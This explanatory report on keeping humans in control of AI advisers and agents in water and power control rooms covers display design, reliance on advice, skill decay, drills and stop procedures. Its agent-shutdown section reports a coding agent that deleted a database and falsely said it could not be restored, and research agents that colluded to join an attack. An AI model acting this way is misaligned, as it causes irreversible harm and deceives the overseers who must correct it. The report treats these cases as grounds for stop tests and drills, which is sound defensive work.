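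Some of the improvement may not have come from the recommendations. Clinicians chose some of their final answers before the recorded report ended, when no recommendation had yet appeared. Of these answers, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in the cases with information alone. Part of this gap arises because the count excludes clinicians who later changed their minds, and part may be chance.

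Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Several worried that going against the system's advice could bring legal trouble or make colleagues distrust them, and one trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real emergency. These fears are a reason for the good-faith protection in the sample authority rule.

Some of this probably applies to control rooms too. Operators also receive information piece by piece, are trained for emergencies and may settle on an explanation early, as they did at Three Mile Island. They may not read advice that arrives after that.

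But three-quarters of the medical recommendations were correct, whereas only 8.7% of the intrusion alerts in the ordinary-period example correspond to a real attack. The clinicians also had no equivalent of the flooded road, because the display drew on the same report they heard. They worked alone, had about two minutes per case, and could not phone anyone. An operator usually has no opinion about a login until the software flags it, so security advice is more likely to shape the operator's first impression than to challenge an existing one.

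### Two older meta-analyses

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped less well when the automation failed. This was most likely when the automation chose actions rather than only analysing information.

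This is a good argument for software that reports an unfamiliar login and leaves the response to the operator. The medical experiment fits that argument only loosely, since clinicians did at least as well with recommendations as with information alone. But they saw the recommendations last, when many had already decided. An operator who sees "cut remote access" at the top of the screen is closer to the situation in the 2014 finding.

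*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. When the AI alone was better, adding people tended to make the results worse than the AI's own.

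The medical experiment shows the same pattern. Clinicians who received recommendations gave the right final answer 64% to 68% of the time, depending on when they chose it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. A display can therefore look successful when people who have AI are compared with people who don't, even when following the software every time would have worked better.

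AI models have improved greatly since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, so an AI that has all the relevant facts will now make better decisions than a person more often. That strengthens the case for letting software act alone on narrow tasks. The improvement matters less for a decision about a pump station if the software has no record of a flooded road, because the operator can still supply that fact.

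Researchers have since examined how to combine the two, including in the comparison by Berger and colleagues described earlier. Others have studied how time pressure affects people, and how people change after seeing the same software's advice many times.

### How time pressure changes reliance

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

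Researchers can measure how far advice moves someone with the *weight of advice*. If *I* is the person's first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If an operator first puts the chance of an attack at 10%, the software gives 50%, and the operator settles on 30%, the weight given to the advice is 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Using a related method, they found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate.

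The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, though doing the task a second time may also have helped. Experts abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one after seeing bad advice about 7% of the time. This was no more frequent under time limits, but the resulting errors were larger and the AI's estimate had more influence. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Other experiments on time pressure seem to conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which hurried people relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less. Part of the explanation may be that hurried people stay closer to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were worse at moving away from wrong predictions. In another, by Cao and colleagues,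 people made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's answer.

The participants in those two experiments were not specialists, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. The results still suggest that screen layout will affect decisions more in an emergency than during routine work. A hurried operator will probably start from the recommended action if it is the largest item at the top of the screen. Showing the login and the state of the pumps first gives the operator a better chance of forming a view before reading the advice.

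### False alarms, repeated exposure and pressing "OK"

Most experiments last an afternoon, but a control room may use the same advisory system for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it. The paper distinguishes four effects, which an invented example can illustrate.

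| Operators' experience of the adviser | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 80% |
| Using it after a year | 74% |
| Lost access to it after a year | 65% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 10 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the change from having used the adviser all along, here a loss of six points. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, the utility's four-point gain after a year. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have just lost the adviser and people who never had it, here a loss of five points. A short trial would measure only the 10-point gain.

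To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the adviser throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Simply switching it on and off between decisions can bias the results, because what people learn from one decision affects the next. The medical experiment varied the order of its displays to limit such effects, but participants saw only 12 cases each, so it could not show the effects of a year of use.

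Habituation can lead to too little or too much reliance. Wang and Baiocchi cite evidence that early mistakes can make people sceptical of an algorithm's later advice. If 8.7% of a detector's alerts are real, there is about a 40% chance that an operator's first ten alerts will all be false. An operator who starts this way could easily conclude that the detector is useless, even if it is working as its designers expected. Telling new staff how many false alerts to expect might help, though it won't make the alerts less tiring.

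A highly accurate adviser creates the opposite problem. NERC's white paper on AI gives operators the final input, but that input means little if pressing "OK" has become a habit. Suppose an adviser makes 50 recommendations a week and one is wrong. If a proper check takes two minutes, finding that error takes 100 minutes a week. On most days the checks find nothing, so a busy operator will gradually stop making them. The log still shows 50 human approvals, but the system now runs as it would without an approval step.

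Asking for fewer approvals is a better remedy than adding a second "Are you sure?" box, which gives the operator no new information and soon becomes another button to press. If 45 of the 50 recommendations are easy to reverse and do little harm when wrong, the utility can let the software carry them out and report. The operator then has five to check properly, which takes ten minutes. The utility can also record how long each recommendation stays on screen, because an operator who approves one after two seconds has not read the login records.

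### Stating the software's confidence

A stated probability lets the operator compare the alert with the threshold for acting. This works only if the number is *calibrated*, meaning that about nine in 100 alerts marked 9% turn out to be real. The number must also be the probability that the alert is real, not the detector's detection rate. A detector that catches 95% of malicious sessions might show "95%" beside an alert whose chance of being an attack is 8.7%, and an operator who took 95% as the chance of an attack would isolate almost every time.

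The measured benefit of showing an AI's confidence is small. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that showed it and those that didn't. In interviews by Mastrianni and colleagues, some doctors found risk levels hard to use on their own, and one wanted to know whether "medium risk" meant the system recommended treatment. The display that combined risk levels with recommendations did not measurably slow decisions, so it probably adds a few seconds.

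A site that has had few real attacks can't check whether its detector is calibrated, but it can still show the source of each probability, for example "about 9 in 100, estimated from other utilities' data". The screen should also show the threshold for current conditions.

### Showing the data that triggered the alert

If a display shows the time and address of a login as well as the software's conclusion, the operator can check the login against the maintenance calendar. These details may also remind the operator of something missing from the software's data, such as where the contractor is working that night.

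In the medical experiment, the display that only collected information was not significantly better than no support, though clinicians said they used it to spot abnormal findings and check their reasoning. The retail-forecasting experiment described earlier found a clearer benefit from showing people which inputs the algorithm used. The two results are compatible because the forecasters, unlike the clinicians, had private information to add. Operators are more like the forecasters when they know something the system doesn't, such as that a road is flooded.

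Written explanations help less consistently than plain data. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice in some experiments and increased it in another. They can also raise clinicians' confidence in a system even when the clinicians think the explanation is poor. A fluent paragraph from a language model could have the same effect on control room operators. The safer design shows the original record first and puts any explanation below it, with a link to each record it cites.

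An operator can read one login record in seconds, but reading 40 takes much longer. The screen should therefore show the few observations that most affected the alert and leave the rest one click away.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Some systems hide their recommendation until the person has recorded a provisional decision. This prevents the person from using the advice as a starting point, and gives them a reason to think again if it differs from their decision. One emergency doctor in the medical experiment found even wrong advice useful for this reason.

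Experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review found that asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice can make them accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong. People also found such systems less useful. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the advice first, and their accuracy was similar. Asking for a judgement first can therefore use up time without improving the decision.

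Rejecting more advice about intrusion alerts could be particularly harmful on a calm night, when the operator should isolate or limit the account even if the alert is probably false. An operator who first records "probably the contractor" may feel committed to leaving the connection open. A better first question is the one suggested earlier, about what information the operator has that the software lacks. The operator can type "road to station flooded, contractor working from home" in a few seconds, without taking a position on whether to cut access. If the software's action has to happen within a minute or so, the screen should skip the question.

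### Offering several options

When a system shows several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject, the operator has to compare their consequences and may notice a narrower action. In the earlier calm-night calculation, the best choice was to limit one account, and a screen that offered only "accept" and "reject" would have hidden it.

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses this approach in a program called GridOptions, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*. The program deals with congestion, when a power line is due to carry more than it safely can. Operators can often relieve a line by switching connections at substations, so that power takes a different path, without paying power stations to change their output. The possible combinations are far too many to check by hand. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes GridOptions as the first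 support tool for such switching in real control rooms. It also cites a 2016 study of the PJM grid in the United States, in which algorithms found better switching actions than those based on operators' prior knowledge and offline studies.

GridOptions, described in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), searches for plans that make different trade-offs between keeping the grid secure and keeping the switching simple. It also looks for plans that use different actions, so the operator doesn't receive several versions of one idea. The screen shows the advantages and disadvantages of each plan for comparison, and the operator chooses one and carries it out.

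There is still little evidence that giving operators several plans, rather than only the best one, improves their decisions. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions showed that even simple switching strategies could reduce congestion by 10% to 20%. That figure measures the effect of switching on congestion, not the effect of offering several plans on operators' decisions.

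Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include a TenneT employee, note that GridOptions gives no measure of uncertainty and doesn't let operators enter a plan of their own to compare with the others. Being able to enter one would be useful in the storm, because the best response might be one that the software didn't suggest, such as asking the contractor to log out and back in.

Operators can also help improve the options. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed switching plans to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules that software can follow. A water utility could do the same with its operators' reasons for refusing an isolation. Each rule would need a review date, since the reason for it, such as a pump's quirk, may disappear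 with the next repair.

Operators using GridOptions have time to compare plans because it looks as far as a day ahead, but an operator facing a suspicious login has only minutes. Engineers therefore have to prepare the options beforehand, and three or four are probably enough.

### Warning about untested conditions

The software, or a simple separate program, can compare current conditions with those in the software's test records and warn the operator when they differ, so the operator knows to give the software's usual accuracy figures less weight. In the experiment described earlier, people's predictions improved when they saw such warnings together with endorsements of the AI, so warnings alone might help less.

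Users may not ask for this feature. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 doctors, 17 wanted the system to recommend treatments, but only three wanted details of how well its model performed. Reading statistics in an emergency would take time. A one-line warning, like the earlier example about backup radio, avoids this delay, especially if it also gives the number of stations now on backup radio.

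A general warning such as "unusual weather" would stay lit throughout every storm, and operators would stop noticing it. Staff at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, working with dozens of permanently lit alarms. The specific warning takes a few seconds to read and shows the operator where to look. GridOptions could use a similar alert, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest for when it recommends a type of action it has not recommended before.

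### One recommendation screen

The sample below combines these measures for the storm-hit pump station. It puts the observation and the state of the pumps above the proposed action, because hurried people tend to stay close to what they see first. Nobody has tested this combination, and the formaldehyde experiment is a reason to keep it short. Before installing it, a utility could compare it with a plain alert on a simulator, with some wrong recommendations included.

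| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The contractor's account logged in at 2:10 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. |
| Age and gaps | Last message from the station at 2:09. Two other stations silent since 1:40. |
| What depends on the connection | The contractor restarts the pumps remotely. Last restart at 2:05, next one likely at about 2:35. |
| Operator's information | "What do you know that the software doesn't?" |
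| Chance of an attack | About 2 in 100 on a storm night with no known campaign. The threshold for cutting all access tonight is 18 in 100. |
| Limits of testing | Not tested with more than three stations on backup radio. Five are on it now. |
| Proposed action | Cut all remote access to pump stations. |
| Other options | Limit the account to this station, cut access for ten minutes while someone phones, or leave it open. |
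| Independent check | Phone the contractor on the number in the utility's own records and ask which pump restarted last. |
| Deadline and default | 2:30 a.m. This station is on the storm list, so access stays open and the alert goes to the duty manager. |
| Response | Accept, choose another option, wait for named evidence until a set time, or refuse. Each takes one click and one line of explanation. |

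## Practising manual operation and reviewing decisions afterwards

The sample screen lets an operator refuse a recommendation, but refusing helps only if somebody can do the work another way. Suppose software has chosen a town's pump schedule for three years and the night shift stops trusting it. If nobody on duty remembers how to balance the tanks by hand, following doubtful advice may be safer than overriding it.

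*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override from operational fallback. It recommends that a control room that relies on AI should sometimes run with part of the AI unavailable, so that staff learn which decisions slow down, which actions need extra approval and which work has to stop.

Manual fallback also wears people out. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from a forum of North American transmission companies, charts how the ability to sustain manual operation declines over time. It distinguishes performing many operations by hand from performing only selected ones. In a hypothetical water utility with 40 pump stations, each station needs a visit every four hours, and each visit takes 40 minutes including travel. One person can cover six stations, so four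 people can cover 24. Covering those 24 around the clock in 12-hour shifts takes eight people. With that many staff, the utility has to decide beforehand which 16 stations to leave unvisited.

### How skills fade and what keeps them alive

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) tested how quickly people forget a plant procedure. They trained 240 engineering students, 80 in each of three studies, to start up a simulated waste-water plant. In one study the steps came in a fixed order, in another some steps depended on a temperature reading, and in the third the students had to run two sequences at once.

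A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. Some practised the start-up four times with the manual, some performed it once as a test, and others worked through exercises about the procedure without operating the plant. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help. The table shows their average mistakes as a share of the maximum possible.

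| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Exercises without the plant | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Students who practised made the fewest mistakes in all three studies, though some of the differences could be due to chance. They had four attempts at the start-up while the tested students had one, so repetition may explain much of the gap. The results for output were less clear. When the steps depended on a reading, the tested students produced more purified gas on average than those who had practised, but this difference could also be due to chance.

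The participants were beginners with one training session, and an operator who has run a plant for years would probably forget more slowly. But operators may also go years between uses of a procedure. The column about steps that depend on a reading is probably the most relevant to a utility, since few emergencies follow a fixed order. In that study, exercises without the plant hardly helped.

There is less evidence from working plants, but it supports the same conclusion. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, gave 24 trainee chemical technicians short refreshers in virtual reality and found that they made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that even minor refreshers reduce the loss of complex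 skills. According to Ruhr University Bochum's summary of the review (2022), watching a video can help, but less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises than from going over the material mentally.

Local knowledge fades too. Klostermann and colleagues describe a chemical plant where flooding from Hurricane Harvey left operators unable to cool a flammable material, which then caught fire. The site had flooded severely before, but none of the experienced operators could remember how bad it had been.

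Research on pilots helps identify which skills need the most practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Infrastructure operators may therefore still be able to work a valve by hand but have trouble deciding which one to turn.

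The most discussed evidence on AI itself comes from medicine and is disputed. Experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that the patients in the two periods differed, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

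A utility still has to work out how often to practise manual operation. It could repeat the same exercise after three months, then six, then twelve, and choose the longest gap after which its staff still perform well.

### A drill with three planted events

The North American power industry holds a large security exercise, GridEx, every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). After the 2023 exercise, the association reported, the organisers advised the industry to look for ways to keep basic grid operation going with minimal data and manual methods. They also wanted alternatives for the voice links between operators. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists recommendations from 2025, including better communication between reliability coordinators and the industry's coordinating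 council in a large emergency.

A utility's own drill should therefore include phone calls to neighbours and a failed phone line, and should put security analysts in the same room as operators. *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (Ramírez-Rodríguez, 2026) describes a US military exercise built around a simulated attack on electrical power, and rates knowledge of the facility as highly as technical skill. The recommendations listed above don't cover wrong advice from software, so a utility has to add that part itself, and three planted events would be enough.

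| Planted event | What the shift sees | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible recommendation that is wrong | Advice to cut all remote access after a login from a new address, which is the contractor's | Phone the contractor, limit the account meanwhile, and refuse the full cut once the call confirms the login |
| A correct recommendation that looks wrong | Advice to block an account that the calendar shows as booked, while the contractor is on holiday and an intruder is using it | Check the booking, learn that the contractor is not logged in, and block the account |
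| Loss of the adviser | A screen that stops updating, with no error message | Notice the old timestamp, tell the duty manager and change to manual fallback |

The drill should include an event in which the automated recommendation is sound, because a shift that meets only bad advice in drills will learn to reject every recommendation. For the same reason, the facilitator should mix in routine alerts and change the order of events each time.

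1. The facilitator sets up a simulator, writes down the right answer to each event, and agrees on a code word that ends the drill if a real emergency starts. A separate crew runs the actual plant.
2. The shift does half an hour of ordinary work with a few routine alerts.
3. The facilitator plants the first two events. Colleagues play the contractor and a neighbouring utility, and answer only what those people would know.
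4. The facilitator freezes the adviser without announcing it. Once the shift notices, it runs the simulated plant by hand for at least an hour, with pumps tripping as they would in a storm.
5. An observer records when the shift noticed each event, what evidence it sought, when it decided, what it did and whether the action worked.
6. Each person writes down what they believed at each point, before the facilitator reveals the answers.

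The times can replace guesses in the authority rule. If shifts typically need 25 minutes to check a login, the 20-minute limit in the sample rule is too short. The engineers estimate that an intruder would need 40 minutes, so the limit could be longer, but not by much.

A utility that does well in the first two practice events can make the third harsher. CISA's CI Fortify programme asks operators to rehearse operating after an attack has permanently disabled their control systems, according to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026). A joint study by the US energy regulator and the grid reliability body (FERC and NERC, 2017) examined a similar problem, how to restore the grid without SCADA after a blackout.

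### Stopping an agent that has work under way

Unlike a system that only gives advice, an agent may leave tasks running when it goes offline. It may have scheduled a valve to close at 3 a.m., sent a second agent a request to restart a pump and emailed a contractor, and closing the agent's window cancels none of these.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a test in which an employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a message waiting to go to a vendor, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Staff then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded each of these events. Tsipursky makes the same case to water utilities in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every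 Pending Task* (2026). Both articles are commentaries without trial results, but a utility can run the test cheaply.

The test should cover agents working together. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026. Some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the numbers are weak evidence of how a commercial product at a water utility would behave. The incident still shows that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group will do.

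In a real emergency, the order of steps matters because an agent may be halfway through a sequence. If it has closed one valve but has not yet opened another, stopping it could leave a pump running against a closed pipe.

1. Put a person or a local controller in charge of whatever equipment the agent is running. If the agent is already doing harm, go to step 2 at once and secure the equipment straight afterwards.
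2. Withdraw the agent's credentials in the control system. Asking the agent to stop depends on the agent complying.
3. Cancel its queued jobs, and do the same for every agent or program to which it has passed work.
4. Tell the people it has contacted, such as contractors, to ignore its requests until someone from the utility calls.
5. Watch the equipment until the latest scheduled job would have run.

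Step 2 is easier if each agent has its own identity and permissions, as a specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends. If three agents share one account, stopping the faulty one also stops the other two, one of which may be controlling chlorine. The utility's contract with the vendor should state which of them has authority to shut an agent down, a question the same article raises.

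Staff should confirm that the agent has stopped by checking the systems that receive its commands. They can try the old credentials on a harmless request to check that the control system refuses it, and look in the controllers' logs for commands that arrived after the cut-off. The agent's own account is weak evidence. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database in July 2025 and told its user that restoring it was impossible, although the database was then restored from saved checkpoints.

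Reloading a plant's saved settings can undo a changed set point, but it can't remove chemicals already added to the water. An executive at Rubrik, a company that sells a rollback product, told IT Brew that actions reaching outside an organisation are harder to undo.

Before restoring an agent, engineers should find out why it went wrong and replay the event on a test system. They should also clear its old command queue, since commands that were safe when issued may now be dangerous, and update the agent's data with any changes people made while it was off, including valves they set by hand. The agent should then pass another stop test and return in stages, first only reading data, then recommending actions for approval, and later acting alone. If engineers can't find the cause, they should keep it limited to reading data.

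### Measuring whether oversight improves decisions

Many utilities could count how often operators override the software, but the count doesn't show whether the overrides helped. In a hypothetical log of 200 recommendations, 160 were right and 40 were wrong.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

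Suppose that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right action and rejecting a right one always leads to a mistake. The total is then 152 + 10 = 162 right decisions, or 81%. Checking has therefore added only two right decisions to the 160 (80%) that the software would have made alone.

The override rate is 18 in 200, or 9%. Another shift with the same rate might have rejected 18 wrong recommendations and no right ones, for a final accuracy of 89%. A third might have rejected 18 right ones and no wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 71%. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell these shifts apart.

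Two other rates are more useful. The operators rejected 25% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, so they clearly had some ability to spot bad advice, though they still accepted three-quarters of it. Rejecting the same number of recommendations at random would have reduced accuracy to about 75%. Ten good overrides out of 18 is weak evidence that overriding helps on balance, because 18 flips of a fair coin would produce at least ten heads about 40% of the time.

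The one-point gain also depends on the assumption about reversals. An operator who correctly rejects a full isolation may then block the wrong account. If that happened in two of the ten good overrides, the gain would disappear.

Accuracy can mislead even more because it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose all 200 recommendations were to isolate on a calm night, and the right ones were those made during real attacks. With the earlier loss figures, each needless isolation loses 1 unit, and isolating during an attack prevents a loss of 45. The ten good overrides would save 10 units and the eight bad ones would lose 360, so operators would raise accuracy from 80% to 81% while increasing total losses by 350 units.

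Reviewers can calculate these figures only if they know which recommendations were right. After an emergency that is often impossible, since an attack stopped in time can look just like a false alarm, and nobody has settled what happened at Oldsmar. If reviewers can't determine whether 20 of the 200 recommendations were right, the accuracy could be anywhere in a range of ten percentage points, which is far wider than the gain they are trying to measure.

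The utility should therefore report unknown cases as unknown, instead of counting an uneventful night as proof that the operator was right. Drills can supply some of the missing information, because the facilitator knows the right answer in every case. If shifts reject five of 20 planted wrong recommendations, the utility has a direct but rough estimate that three-quarters of bad advice gets through. Operators expect tricks on a simulator, so they will probably catch more wrong recommendations there than on an ordinary night.

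### Reviewing a decision by what people knew

A review should begin by saving the evidence. The Polish heat plant lost its controllers' logs when staff reset the controllers, and people's memories change once they hear how things turned out. Everyone involved should write a short account within a day, before discussing the incident with each other.

The facilitator then prepares a file that stops at the moment of the decision. It contains what was on the screen, what callers had said and how much time was left. Two people who don't know the outcome, perhaps an operator from another shift and a security analyst, read it and say what they would have done. This limits the effect of hindsight, though in a small utility it may be hard to find anyone who doesn't already know what happened. The group looks at the outcome only after both readers have answered.

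Suppose the operator in the storm kept remote access open because the contractor confirmed being logged in, and reviewers later found in the logs that an intruder had been using a second session. If the screen showed only one session, the decision was reasonable and the display needs fixing. If it showed two and the operator asked only "Are you logged in?", the operator needs practice asking better questions. The outcome is the same in both cases, so reviewers who judged the decision by its outcome would miss the difference.

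The utility should also review some decisions that caused no trouble, chosen at random from both acceptances and refusals. Otherwise its reviews will have the same gap as public inquiries, which seldom examine good decisions.

Each review can improve the software as well as the operators. If the operator refused a recommendation because of a flooded road, engineers might connect the adviser to the council's road reports or add the station to the storm list. If the operator refused because a pump won't restart by itself, it may be best to repair the pump.

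Someone has to verify the fact first, because one operator's mistaken belief does more damage once the software applies it on every shift. Engineers should also test each change against simulated attacks. For example, a rule to ignore unfamiliar addresses during storms would have prevented the false alert about the contractor, but it would also help an intruder who waited for a storm to attack.

Real attacks are rare at any one site, so a utility also needs to learn from other utilities. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two new reviews in June. One covers a SCADA failover event, in which control passes to a backup system, and the other covers a telecommunications failure caused by poor oversight of contractors. A utility could base its next drill on either event.

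### Dependence across many utilities

Even if a drill shows that operators in one control room can't manage without their automated adviser, it won't show that 30 other utilities rely on the same vendor and would lose their advisers at the same time.

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a monitoring framework that the research institute is developing with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The work includes detailed evidence from energy and water and further analysis of food and telecommunications. The framework separates how much an organisation uses AI, what could make that use fragile (such as dependence on a few vendors or loss of staff skills), and how well the organisation has prepared for failure. The researchers are using interviews, surveys and workshops with operators and regulators. These methods can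 show which utilities say they have a manual fallback, but drill results would be better evidence that the fallback works.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argue in *Load-Bearing* that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. They expect AI to replace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare AI adoption to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have. They also point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator's AI adviser runs in a data centre on the same grid, a blackout could therefore cut off the adviser when the operator needs it.

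Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place soon, before changing course becomes too expensive. Preserving skills is most urgent, because a utility can buy a backup server in weeks but can't quickly replace a retired operator. When millions of Americans lost their jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to bring back retired programmers who knew COBOL, an old computer language, to keep unemployment payments going. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) uses that example to argue for a reserve of trained people in essential jobs, including grid dispatchers and water-treatment operators. Members would recertify periodically and take part in drills.

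RAND concedes that such a reserve would look unproductive until someone needed it, and gives no estimate of its cost. A reservist from another town would know how pumps work in general, but not which pump at a particular station needs a valve closed before it will restart. Written procedures can pass on some of that knowledge, so reservists should train with those procedures at the stations where they would serve.
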